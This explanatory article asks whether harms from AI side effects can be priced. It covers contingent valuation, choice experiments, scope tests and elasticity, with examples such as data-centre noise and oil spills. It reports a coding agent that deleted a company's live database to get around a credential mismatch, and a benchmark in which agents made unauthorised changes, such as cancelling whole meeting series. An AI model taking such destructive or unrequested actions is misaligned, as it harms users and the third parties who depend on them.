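# Can the harms of AI side effects be given credible monetary values?

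## What would a price on an AI side effect measure, and who needs one?

AI side effects are unintended harms from building or using an AI system. They range from an email sent to the wrong customer to a higher electricity bill in a town with a new data centre. The main economic tools for limiting such harms are taxes, tradable permits, liability and insurance. These all work in money, so someone has to put a monetary value on the harm. Market prices provide that value for a wrecked car, but lost sleep, lost privacy and a polluted river have no market price. The usual way to value them is to ask people what they would pay to avoid them. Economists have argued for about forty years over whether the answers mean anything, most fiercely since the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989.

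### Two meanings of "side effect"

In AI safety research, a side effect is an unintended change that an AI agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) makes to its surroundings while doing its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, used the example of an agent that knocks over a vase. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise breaking it. But when a goal covers only one aspect of a large environment, no designer can list everything it leaves out, so later researchers looked for a general measure. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for such agents, scored side effects by measuring how far the world had moved from a chosen baseline state.

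Leib (2026) reported a real case for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor was doing routine work for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and deleted a storage volume to get around it. This erased the company's live database, including three months of reservations, in about nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours, until the hosting provider restored the data from backups.

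Smaller versions of this are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer releases have since replaced. Each model did 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one change that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request covered only one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but much of that came from ambiguous requests, where any action before asking for clarification counted as a breach. Among successful runs with clear requests, it was 4.1%. The test would also count a stray meeting invitation and a leaked contract as one breach each, whereas a monetary value would reflect how much harm each one did.

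Economists use "side effect" differently, to mean an *externality* of AI firms' business, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Arthur Pigou described the idea in 1920, using factory smoke as an example, but did not use the word. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses eight possible AI externalities, including utility prices, job losses, misinformation, privacy loss and the risk of catastrophe. One of its cases is Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

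Not all of that $27 is strictly an externality. When more buyers compete for the same power, the price rises and money moves from households to generators, which economists normally treat as a transfer, not a loss to society. A clearer case is when a utility builds for data-centre demand that never arrives and, with the regulator's approval, recovers the cost from all its customers. Faivre and Cen point out that households can then pay more even if their use has not changed. Ohio's utility commission has responded by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years.

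The two meanings only partly overlap. PocketOS was a party to the deal for its coding agent, so it could have bargained over the risk of its own losses or bought a different tool. The car rental firms had no such deal with the agent's maker, so their lost hours are much closer to an externality, as is the confusion of a stranger who receives a misdirected email. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes had an effect visible outside the user's own workspace.

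### Who needs the figure

Each of the four market tools calls for a different piece of information about the harm.

- A corrective tax should equal the external harm of one more unit of the activity, so the tax authority needs the harm per extra megawatt-hour, decibel or query, and not only the total.
- With tradable permits, a regulator caps the total amount of an activity and firms trade the right to engage in it; the market then finds the permit price, but the regulator needs an estimate of the harm to choose a sensible cap.
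- Under liability, a court makes whoever caused a harm compensate the victims, so it needs the size of the loss to those particular people, after the event.
- An insurer needs to know, before the event, how likely claims are and how large they will be.

An insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, so if courts award nothing for a harm because nobody can value it, the premiums will not reflect that harm.

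### What the money stands for

Economists measure a harm by the money that would offset it in the eyes of the person who bears it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that a person would give up to avoid a harm or obtain a benefit. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least that a person would take as compensation for bearing a harm or losing a benefit. Take someone with income *M* who lives near a data centre, and write *u*(income, surroundings) for how well off that person is. The two amounts are then the solutions of two equations:

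*u*(*M* − WTP, quiet) = *u*(*M*, noisy)

*u*(*M* + WTA, noisy) = *u*(*M*, quiet)

In the first equation, the person is equally well off paying for quiet or keeping the money and living with the noise. In the second, the person is equally well off with noise and compensation or with quiet and no compensation. The appropriate measure depends on who has the right to decide. If residents are entitled to quiet, the firm owes them their WTA; if the firm is entitled to make noise, the relevant sum is the residents' WTP. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) accept that logic in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, a set of recommendations by twelve specialists, but note that most researchers measure WTP anyway because good WTA questions are hard to write.

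Both measures can cover more than direct experience. *Use value* comes from using or encountering a thing, such as the angler's interest in a river or the neighbour's interest in a quiet bedroom. *Passive-use value* is the value a person puts on something without using it. Someone may want the fish to survive in a river that supplies a data centre's cooling water, even if they will never visit it. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, note that other writers call this non-use, existence or stewardship value, and that many count the wish to leave something to later generations as part of it. They say passive-use value may make up much of the total value of some environmental goods.

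### Watching people or asking them

Researchers can find these amounts in two ways. *Revealed preference* methods infer a value from what people buy, sell or do. If houses near a data centre sell for less than similar houses elsewhere, the difference is some evidence of the price buyers put on noise. *Stated preference* methods use people's survey answers about choices that a researcher presents to them.

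Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, describe revealed preference and surveys as having opposite strengths. Revealed preference uses real behaviour, but the effect of the harm on that behaviour is often hard to separate from other influences. For example, a cheap house near a data centre may also be near a motorway. Surveys ask about the harm directly, but they only record what people say they would do. Surveys can also value harms that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as a harm that hasn't happened yet and so hasn't affected house prices, or damage to a distant river that people care about without buying anything as a result. Johnston and colleagues write that surveys are the only means available for measuring passive-use value.

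The main survey method is *contingent valuation*, in which the researcher describes a change and asks whether, or how much, the respondent would pay for it. The method gets its name because the answer depends on the description. Two economists, Howard Bowen and Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, proposed such surveys in the 1940s, and in 1963 Robert Davis applied the idea to hunters and tourists in a wilderness area for his Harvard dissertation. Paul Samuelson had written in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in misreporting how much he wants a public good, an objection that still shapes the method. The method spread nonetheless, and a 2011 bibliography listed more than 7,500 studies and papers from over 130 countries, according to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis.

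### A survey about noise, step by step

Suppose a data centre's cooling fans hum all night in a region with a million households. The regional government could require quieter fans and a sound wall, and it wants to know what less noise would be worth to residents.

The researchers must first tell respondents what the present state is, what it would be after the change, and what would bring the change about. For example, the hum now reaches 55 decibels at night outside the nearest homes, and new fans and a wall would reduce it to 45. Johnston and colleagues warn against vague words such as "high" and "low", and recommend holding at least four to six focus groups beforehand to find out whether people understand and believe the description. Respondents need to believe it because anyone who thinks the wall won't work is valuing a worse programme than the one described.

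The next choice is the method of payment, which here is a single compulsory charge on every household's electricity bill, collected by the region only if the programme goes ahead. Asking about a voluntary donation could distort the answers, because people might name a generous sum to help the project along if they expected no collection, or a small one if they expected a collection and wanted to let others pay. The OECD chapter cites a study in Boulder County, Colorado, in which residents stated significantly lower values for a new open space when the payment was a tax than when it was a contribution to a trust fund. A compulsory charge also has a drawback, since some people object to any new charge, whatever it buys.

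The researchers then show each household one cost, drawn at random from $10, $20, $40 and $80. The random draw means the four groups of households should be alike in income, hearing and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error must come from the cost.

The household votes yes or no, as in a referendum. This format is meant to address Samuelson's objection. A household that values quiet at $30 gains by voting yes at a cost of $20 and no at $40, so a false answer doesn't help it in either case. The argument holds only if respondents believe that their vote may influence the decision and that they will really have to pay. For these reasons, Johnston and colleagues prefer a single yes-or-no question for public goods. But the format yields little information per person, and it typically produces higher values than alternatives such as asking people for the most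 they would pay or showing them a card with a range of amounts. Some of the difference may come from people who say yes to be agreeable.

After the vote, researchers ask debriefing questions to find out whether respondents believed the description and why any of them voted "no". Some may have decided that quiet was not worth $40, while others may think the data centre's owner should pay. Those who give the second reason are rejecting the question, so their votes don't show how much they value quiet. Researchers ask about age, income and similar characteristics last, so that they can compare the sample with the population.

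Suppose 70% of households vote yes at $10, 50% at $20, 20% at $40 and 5% at $80. Because the groups are alike, the researchers can treat the four shares as if the whole region had voted at each price. If 70% would accept $10 and only 50% would accept $20, then 20% have a limit between $10 and $20. A cautious researcher counts their limit as $10, the highest cost the votes show they would accept, and likewise uses the bottom of the range for all other households.

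| Highest cost accepted | Share of households | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 100% − 70% = 30% | 30% × $0 = $0 |
| $10 | 70% − 50% = 20% | 20% × $10 = $2 |
| $20 | 50% − 20% = 30% | 30% × $20 = $6 |
| $40 | 20% − 5% = 15% | 15% × $40 = $6 |
| $80 | 5% | 5% × $80 = $4 |

The contributions add up to $18 per household, or $18 million for a million households. Economists call this the Turnbull lower bound. If the votes are truthful, the average value per household is at least $18, because no group's value can be less than the amount it accepted.

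The votes give much less information about how far the average lies above the floor. If the yes share falls in straight segments from 100% at zero cost through the four observed points, and nobody would pay more than $80, the average is $26.50. If the top 5% would pay $500 each, the floor rises from $18 to $39, and no vote in the survey could rule that out. The median is $20, because half of households vote yes at that price, making it the highest charge that could still get half the votes. The OECD chapter treats the average as the correct figure for cost-benefit analysis and the median as the better guide to what most people would accept.

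Multiplying $18 by a million households to get $18 million is as open to doubt as the $18 itself, because it assumes that the sample represents all of them, including those too far away to hear anything. If the programme matters only to the 100,000 nearest households, and the $18 comes from them, the total is $1.8 million. Johnston and colleagues concede that researchers typically do not know where the affected population ends.

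The cautious figure of $18 million is enough for some decisions. If the fans and the wall cost $12 million, the programme's benefits exceed its cost even on that figure. A tax authority would also need to know the harm per decibel to set a rate. Dividing $18 million by the ten decibels gives $1.8 million per decibel, but that is the right rate only if each decibel does the same harm. The survey can't show whether it does, because respondents valued all ten decibels together.

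### Choice experiments

A *choice experiment* can value the parts separately. Respondents choose between options that differ in cost and other features. One option might have 50 decibels of noise at night, take a little water from the river and cost $30. Another might have 45 decibels, take more water and cost $40. A third might leave everything as it is and cost nothing. Researchers then fit a statistical model to many such choices to estimate how much each feature affects people's decisions. If an extra decibel reduces an option's appeal by 0.06 on the model's scale and an extra dollar reduces it by 0.03, people would pay 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = $2 to avoid one decibel.

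A choice experiment estimates the per-unit value that a corrective tax requires, and each respondent supplies far more information than a single vote would. But the task is harder, and the incentives to answer truthfully are weaker, since a person who faces a series of choices may start to answer strategically. The wider dispute over survey values also applies to choice experiments. Carson and Czajkowski, who defend stated preference, regard them as one form of contingent valuation. They argue that single yes-or-no questions, given enough separate samples, could estimate anything that a choice experiment can, so the real advantage of choice experiments is that they save money.

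### When a value is credible

Any competent survey firm could produce the $18. Whether anyone should base a tax or a damages award on it depends on four tests.

The value should rise with the harm. Households that would get a 20-decibel noise reduction should offer more than households that would get 10. If both groups offer $18, the figure reflects a general dislike of noise and can't be used to set a rate per decibel. The value should also match what people would actually pay. If the region held a binding vote on a $20 charge, about half the households should still vote yes.

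A credible value must also stay about the same when the wording or method changes. The $18 should not become $60 because the researchers showed a card of amounts or asked about the river first. Where house prices measure the same harm, they should give a similar value.

Finally, the value has to represent everyone harmed. A sample can miss renters or night workers, and an analyst can drop the people who refused to name a price. Even with a perfect sample, the result reflects the distribution of income, because what people would pay depends on what they have. The OECD chapter reports that stated values usually rise with income, though less than in proportion, and Faivre and Cen find that the burdens of data centres fall more often on rural and low-income residents. If the same hum disturbs sleep equally in two districts and one is much poorer, a survey will tend to put a lower price on quiet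 there. Analysts can reweight the answers to allow for income, but how much weight to give a poor household's dollar is a moral judgement that they can't derive from a survey of willingness to pay.

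## Do people state higher values for larger harms?

A survey can support a tax rate per decibel only if people offer more to avoid more noise. Researchers check this with a *scope test*, in which they describe different amounts of the same good to separate, randomly chosen groups and compare what each group would pay. If the groups offer about the same, the answers are insensitive to scope.

Critics of contingent valuation say that people usually don't state higher values for larger harms. Defenders concede that this happens in some surveys, but blame the design of those surveys. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, sees the real dispute as whether careful design can generally prevent the problem.

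### Three effects that look alike

Part of the disagreement arises because the term *embedding effect*, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch in 1992, has come to cover two different findings. The first is that people give a good a similar value alone and as part of a larger package, which is a sign of scope insensitivity. The second is that people give a good a lower value when it appears late in a list than when it appears early. This is an effect of order, and economic theory predicts it.

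*Part-whole confusion*, in which respondents value something larger or smaller than what the researcher described, can look like scope insensitivity. In Carson's example, a habitat contains five endangered species. Researchers tell one group that buying the habitat will protect all five, and tell another that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that the purchase would save all five anyway, in which case both groups are offering money for the same thing.

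Carson separates these effects with three nested goods, A, B and C, where A contains B and B contains C. Suppose A is cleaning up ten lakes, B is cleaning up five of the ten, and C is cleaning up one of the five. A resident values the first clean lake at $10, the second at $9, and so on down to $1 for the tenth. Researchers ask Group I about A, then how much less they would pay for A without B, then for A without C. Group II starts with B, and Group III hears only about C. If everyone has this resident's preferences, the answers are:

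| Good | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten lakes | $55 | | |
| B: five of the ten | $15 | $40 | |
| C: one of the five | $1 | $6 | $10 |

The bottom row gives three values for the same lake, although nobody's preferences have changed. A tenth clean lake adds little for someone who already has nine, because the other nine are substitutes for it. Someone who has paid for those nine also has less money left for the tenth. Carson's prediction that a good is valued less the later it appears in a list assumes that people want more of each good as their income rises and that the goods are substitutes. The second assumption might fail for lakes that form a single canoe route, since each would be worth more if the others were clean.

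A scope test compares only the first answer from each group, here $55, $40 and $10. In economic theory, the part can't be worth more than the whole, as long as nobody dislikes the extra lakes. The two can be worth the same, because someone might get no benefit from lakes six to ten. But equal values imply that the extra amount is worth nothing, which is often hard to believe.

### Ontario's lakes and a rescue service

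Kahneman started the dispute in 1984, at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, with a graph from a short telephone survey. Ontario residents had said how much extra tax they would pay to maintain fishing quality in the Muskoka region, in the Haliburton region and in the whole province. In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (2001), Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues describe the three demand curves as very similar in shape and size. Kahneman concluded that people would pay almost as much for one region as for all of Ontario, and that their answers expressed ideology rather than economic value.

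Textbooks repeated the example as established fact. Carson went back to the graph and found that Kahneman had never published a statistical test of the claim. By Carson's reading, people offered about 50% more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka, a larger difference than the "only slightly higher" amount Kahneman and Knetsch later reported. Still, 50% is a modest increase for a whole province over one small part of it. People who fish only in Muskoka might have good reason to offer little more for the whole province, but the survey was too brief to show whether respondents had such a reason.

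Kahneman and Knetsch added a new telephone experiment in 1992, with the same structure as the lakes in the table above. Everyone heard a description of a broad set of public services. One group then valued better environmental services, then better disaster preparedness as a part of those services, and finally better equipment and trained personnel for rescues as a part of that. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue improvements. Carson reprints the average answers, with medians in brackets:

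| Good | Group I (66 people) | Group II (78 people) | Group III (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 ($10) | $151.60 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 ($1) | $74.65 ($16) | $122.64 ($25) |

People valued the rescue improvements at $123 alone and $14 at the end of a list, a ninefold difference. The lake example produces a tenfold difference from stable preferences, so this gap does not prove that people answered irrationally. The critics Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman thought that income and substitution effects were too small to explain such gaps, and argued that a true valuation should not depend on the order of the questions. Whoever is right, an agency still has to choose between $14 and $123. The choice should depend on whether it is valuing one programme on its own or as an addition to a long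 list that people are already paying for. If an agency surveys fifty harms separately and adds up the answers, the total will be too high.

The scope test compares the average first answers from the three groups, which were $136, $152 and $123. Kahneman and Knetsch found no statistically significant difference between them and concluded that the size of the package had no discernible effect. Carson replies that the first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, so comparing $136 with $152 does not test scope. Between the second and third groups, the average fell in the expected direction, from $152 to $123, and the median halved. But with fewer than 80 people in each group and averages several times the medians, a gap of $29 could easily be chance, so the experiment is too small to support either side.

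### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known scope test followed the Exxon Valdez spill. Exxon expected the government to base part of its claim on a contingent valuation survey, so it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study the method. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team studied them. In the study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), recruiters stopped shoppers in two malls in and near Atlanta in May and June 1991. The shoppers filled in a questionnaire about using wire-net covers to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. Depending on the version, it said the covers would save 2,000 birds (398 people), 20,000 (408) or 200,000 (399). Respondents wrote down the most their household would pay.

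The averages were $80, $78 and $88, according to both Carson and Heberlein and colleagues. The median was $25 in all three groups. The average was 10% higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, a difference that could have been due to chance. The team concluded that current methods of estimating passive-use values were not valid or reliable enough for assessing damages.

Carson has several complaints about the study. It was a quick survey in a shopping mall, and many of the respondents were young; Desvousges and colleagues report that nearly half were under 30. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who thought in percentages would have seen three small harms rather than a hundredfold range. The researchers had to set aside 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or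 objected to the question. After trimming the highest and lowest answers, Carson found a statistically significant relationship between value and the share of birds saved, but the averages still did not rise steadily. He concedes that anyone who accepts a mall survey as evidence should count this one as evidence for the critics' view.

Two other experiments that Exxon sponsored are less clear. David Schkade and John Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. From the smallest number of birds to the largest, the average answers were $84, $62 and $122. After Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages rose steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. Those two answers had obscured the increase, though removing answers after seeing the results can also create a pattern by accident. Diamond and colleagues found no significant difference between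 what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. But other groups in the same study offered $29 for the largest of those areas and $79 for all 57 wilderness areas in the region, which cover about ten times the acreage. Carson calculates that this difference is far too large to be due to chance.

### How often surveys pass

In 1994, Diamond and Hausman wrote that the studies by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative tests of this question they knew of. Carson searched the literature for surveys that had asked separate groups about different amounts of a good, and listed 31 in which people offered significantly more money for larger amounts. The goods ranged from hospital waiting times in Britain to debris on distant beaches. In 19 of the studies, passive-use value was probably important, so the result was not limited to things that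 people use. Two of the 31 were Carson's reanalyses of Exxon experiments, and he had worked on six others.

Carson found only a few failures. He attributes them to small samples, poor descriptions, telephone or mall interviews, and doubts about whether the larger programme would happen. His best evidence that design matters comes from researchers who revised their own surveys. In one pilot survey, anglers put the same value on partial and complete information about toxins in fish. After the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand, anglers valued the complete information more. A study of air quality had the same result.

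Carson also notes that stated values range across surveys from $0.65 for a higher catch limit on a Florida fish to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This disproves the claim that people name the same sum for everything. It is weaker evidence that they distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000, because a catch limit and a medical treatment are much easier to tell apart.

The 31 passes disprove the claim that survey answers are always insensitive, but they do not show that a competent survey will pass. Heberlein and colleagues count four outright failures and two mixed results among 22 relevant tests in Carson's review, and suggest that failing one test in five would cast doubt on a theory in physics. Chung (2025) reports in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* that a later review by Burrows and colleagues found a higher failure rate, with 27 of 59 studies of passive-use values failing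 a test with separate groups. Among studies of forests, 7 of 11 failed. A survey passes if the difference in values is unlikely to be due to chance, so even a very small difference can pass in a large sample.

Blaming a failed scope test on bad survey design is convincing only when researchers can identify the flaw independently of the test, as with the mislabelled bird numbers, or fix it and get a different result, as with the anglers. If they judge a survey to be badly designed because it failed the test, no failure can ever count as evidence against the method.

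### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch explained flat values differently, arguing that respondents were paying for the "moral satisfaction of contributing to public goods". Helping to save 2,000 birds may feel about as good as helping to save 200,000, so people offer the same amount. Kahneman and Knetsch also called this feeling a *warm glow*, a term they took from James Andreoni's work on why people give to charity.

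Most economists reply that if a person would actually pay $80 for the programme, it is worth $80 to that person, whatever the motive. Glenn Harrison answered, "I call my utility 'jolly'", and said that Kahneman and Knetsch could call theirs what they liked. His serious objection was that the label leads to no observable prediction. Kahneman and Knetsch had also allowed that a bigger cause might give more moral satisfaction, so their account could fit values that rise with the size of the cause as well as values that stay flat.

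The economists' reply works adequately for a single yes-or-no decision. If residents would pay $18 for quieter fans partly because helping the neighbourhood feels good, they are still better off with the fans and the charge than with neither. The reply works badly for a tax, because the right rate depends on how much the payment rises with each extra unit of harm, and a good feeling that stays the same regardless of the harm does not affect that increase. It also works badly for damages. An oil company that kills birds harms people who care about the birds, but it does not take away anyone's pleasure in contributing to a rescue, so an award that included that pleasure would charge the company for a loss it had not caused.

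Carson also sees a problem when stated values do not rise with the size of the harm. He argues that economists can ignore people's motives only if people would really pay and clearly understand what they are paying for, and that this insensitivity suggests one of those conditions has failed. He adds that Andreoni's theory of warm glow covers voluntary gifts, not anonymous taxes. If people get no warm glow from such taxes, it should distort answers less in a survey with a compulsory charge than in one that asks for donations.

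### Four oil spills in the Arctic

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) checked several of these explanations in one survey, reported in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*. In April 2013, they told 1,400 Norwegians that a ship accident would certainly cause an oil spill in the Lofoten islands within ten years unless the government took new precautions. Each person read about a small, medium, large or very large spill, with figures for dead birds and seals, kilometres of soiled coast and the time until seafood would be safe again. Respondents then voted on an annual tax of between NOK 100 and NOK 2,500 to prevent it.

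The estimated values rose at every step, from NOK 1,086 a year for the small spill to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 for the very large one, or from about $116 to $200 at the exchange rate of early 2020. Only the difference between the smallest and largest spills was statistically clear. The very large spill would soil 80 times as much coast as the small one (400 kilometres compared with 5), and its estimated value was 1.7 times as high. A second estimation method, which makes fewer assumptions about how values are spread across the population, gave almost identical figures for the three smaller spills and a higher one only for the largest.

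Stated values rose little with the size of the spill partly because respondents doubted that the larger spills would happen. The survey presented every spill as certain, but when asked, respondents put the chance of the small spill at 54% on average and that of the very large one at 27%. Many had therefore been valuing protection against a large harm that they thought unlikely. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted the estimates to give all four spills the same likelihood, the largest value (NOK 2,394) was 2.3 times the smallest (NOK 1,020).

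Lopes and Kipperberg also looked for warm glow by identifying people who said that the sum was what they usually gave to charity or that they would pay for any good environmental purpose. Adjusting for these answers lowered all four values, by between NOK 305 and NOK 528, but the gap between the values for the smallest and largest spills barely changed, from NOK 783 to NOK 796. This is consistent with warm glow adding a roughly fixed sum to each answer, regardless of the spill's size. The result is suggestive at best, because the estimates are imprecise and the study had already excluded people whose only reasons were of this kind.

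They prefer another explanation for the remaining flatness in stated values, which is that Norwegians regard Lofoten as exceptional and might consider it ruined by any serious spill, whatever the length of coast soiled. If that is right, the survey measured their values correctly and a tax per kilometre would misrepresent the harm. A scope test alone cannot distinguish respondents who think most of the damage comes with the first few kilometres from those who never noticed the number.

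### Trees people overlooked and a forest they could see

Some respondents do overlook the size of a harm. *Valuing Hemlock Woolly Adelgid Control in Public Forests* (Giguere, Moore and Whitehead, 2018) reports a survey of 907 people in North Carolina on what they would pay to protect hemlock trees on federal land from an invasive insect. The programmes differed in how much they would protect for ecological and for social reasons, and respondents reported which features they had ignored when choosing. Once the statistical model accounted for these reports, respondents offered significantly more for larger programmes of both kinds.

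The result suggests that an average can look insensitive to a programme's size because it mixes people who paid attention to the size with people who ignored it. It doesn't show how to count the people who ignored it. If size made no difference to them, extra protection is worth nothing to them, and a fair average must include those zeros. If they ignored it to save effort, the zeros understate how much they value extra protection. The same survey can therefore support considerably different tax rates, depending on which explanation is assumed.

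A better presentation might help people notice the scale. Chung showed people at a London laboratory a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest. About half of them wore a virtual reality headset in a room heated to 32°C that smelled of rain on soil, and the rest watched a video on a tablet. Both tours ended with satellite images of two programmes, which would protect 20% and 50% of the forest. The analysis covered 246 people, about two-thirds of them students. From the smaller programme to the larger, the average offer rose from £7.20 to £12.76 with virtual reality and from £6.27 to £10.49 with video, and the median rose from £3 to £5 in both groups. Virtual reality brought no significant improvement over video.

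Half of the participants made real donations to the conservation charity WWF from their own money. These donations were about a fifth as large as the hypothetical offers, but they increased by similar proportions when the protected area was larger. Real donations rose by 57% with video and 73% with virtual reality, while hypothetical offers rose by 70% and 78%. Sensitivity to scope therefore does not guarantee that the amounts are right.

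The experiment had no group that read only a text description, so it does not show that pictures make people sensitive to the size of a harm. Everyone also valued both programmes, which makes the test easier to pass. Kahneman had objected that people who see two amounts side by side will offer more for the larger one just to be consistent. Carson answers with a survey on Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued a second rise in the water level more than the first, but a third rise much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. They were evidently paying attention to the details. Even so, a person who sees a single programme, as voters usually do, has no second amount to compare it with.

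### Which AI harms are likely to fail the test

These experiments suggest that insensitivity is more likely when the good is vague, the numbers are large or people doubt that the programme will work. None of them concerned AI, but AI's side effects vary greatly in all three respects.

When a good is vaguely defined, people decide for themselves what it means. When Heberlein and colleagues interviewed property owners in northern Wisconsin, most of them treated "biodiversity" as another word for nature. They thought deer added to it, although biologists complained that the region had so many deer that plant species were disappearing. Those owners could hardly give sensible values for biodiversity in two counties compared with all of northern Wisconsin. Misinformation and damage to public debate are similarly vague AI harms. Asked to value "10% less AI misinformation", one respondent may think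 of a fake advert and another of a stolen election. A data centre's hum is much easier to describe, and researchers can play respondents recordings of it at 45 and 55 decibels.

Unfamiliarity seems to matter less than vagueness, or at least the evidence for it is weaker. Some earlier studies found that users of a good respond more to its size than non-users do. But Lopes and Kipperberg found no clear difference between people who had and had not visited Lofoten, and Carson's list includes many passed tests for goods that most respondents would never see.

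When harms are large, the values people state rise little with further increases, partly because each additional unit really is worth less to them. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant pandas in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat but almost nothing for another hectare at 200. Most respondents also have no way to picture large numbers, such as the ten thousand or ten million people whose personal data an AI system might leak. A researcher could instead ask what people would pay to reduce the chance that their own records leak. That makes the harm more personal, but it replaces a large number with a small probability, and Carson reports that early surveys on food safety did not find higher values for larger cuts in risk.

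People can even state a lower value for preventing a larger harm if they doubt that the programme will work. In a Kentucky survey, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they did not believe that a programme could save every one. People could likewise offer less for a programme that promises to stop 95% of the unauthorised changes that AI agents make than for one that promises to stop half. Programmes to prevent an AI catastrophe have all of these problems. Lopes and Kipperberg asked people how likely they thought each size of spill was, and allowed for the answers when comparing the values. Researchers who value an AI harm could do the same, and could also ask how likely people think the programme is to work.

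## How much higher should the values be, and can the statistics tell?

A survey can pass a scope test even if the stated value barely rises with the harm. Suppose that in the noise survey, doubling the noise reduction raised the cautious estimate from $18 to $18.90 per household. With 20,000 households voting on each programme, that 5% increase would be statistically significant, and the survey would pass. With 200 voting on each, the survey could fail even if the estimate rose by more than a quarter, to $23, because an increase of that size could be due to chance.

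In 1993, an expert panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration wanted survey values to respond "adequately" to the size of a harm. A year later, four of its members explained that "plausible" would have been a better word and that they had not meant statistical significance. They added that plausibility is a matter of judgement and depends on the case. Some researchers have since tried to quantify that judgement, while critics of the surveys have preferred a test that doesn't require it.

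### Scope elasticity

*Scope elasticity* is the percentage change in willingness to pay divided by the percentage change in the harm. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% larger harm raises the value by 10%. At 0.4 it raises the value by 4%, and at 0 the value doesn't move. For large changes, economists often measure both percentages from the midpoint, so that the result is the same whichever end they start from:

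scope elasticity = (change in WTP ÷ average WTP) ÷ (change in harm ÷ average harm)

Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, apply this to wind turbines. In April 2019, they asked people in two Norwegian counties to choose between energy plans that differed in the number of new turbines, the household's monthly electricity bill and several other features. On average, households would pay NOK 256 a month to avoid 600 turbines and NOK 373 to avoid 3,000. The value rises by NOK 117, or 37% of the average of the two values. The number of turbines rises by 2,400, or 133% of the average of the two numbers. The elasticity is therefore 37 ÷ 133, or about 0.28. The paper's own estimate is 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.50.

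A low elasticity greatly affects how a tax should be set. These households would pay about NOK 0.43 a month for each of the first 600 turbines avoided, NOK 0.18 for each of the next 600, and less than NOK 0.01 for each of the 1,800 after that. The last figure is very imprecise, but if people feel the same way about data centres, the tenth in a county should be taxed much less than the first.

The analyst's choice of model also affects the result. Many choice experiments use a straight-line model, in which every extra unit has the same value. Dugstad and colleagues fitted both that model and a more flexible one to the same answers:

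| New turbines avoided | Straight-line model (NOK a month) | Flexible model (NOK a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 41 | 256 |
| 1,200 | 82 | 362 |
| 3,000 | 205 | 373 |

The flexible model fits the answers better than the straight-line model, and its value for avoiding the first 600 turbines is six times as high. The straight-line model gives an elasticity of exactly 1 whatever people choose, as long as they value the feature at all. The $2 per decibel in the invented choice experiment on data-centre noise also assumes a straight line, so it would not be evidence that people value ten decibels ten times as much as one.

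Dugstad and colleagues reviewed ten earlier choice experiments on the environment and found that four had used only straight-line models. They also checked 22 studies of wind power, none of which discussed scope. Where the models were flexible enough to show an elasticity, it ranged from 0.23, for the number of young fish in a restored kelp forest, to 1.29, for forest lost to climate change over 150 years. Several other features had no significant effect on people's choices, which implies an elasticity of zero. In the Norwegian data, the estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.58.

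Economic theory rules out very few of these results. Amiran and Hagen proved in 2010 that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the elasticity lies between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0. A person may get most of the benefit from the first few units. Burrows and colleagues nonetheless suggested 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. John Whitehead, an economist who has defended contingent valuation for decades, replies in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) that neither number has an objective justification.

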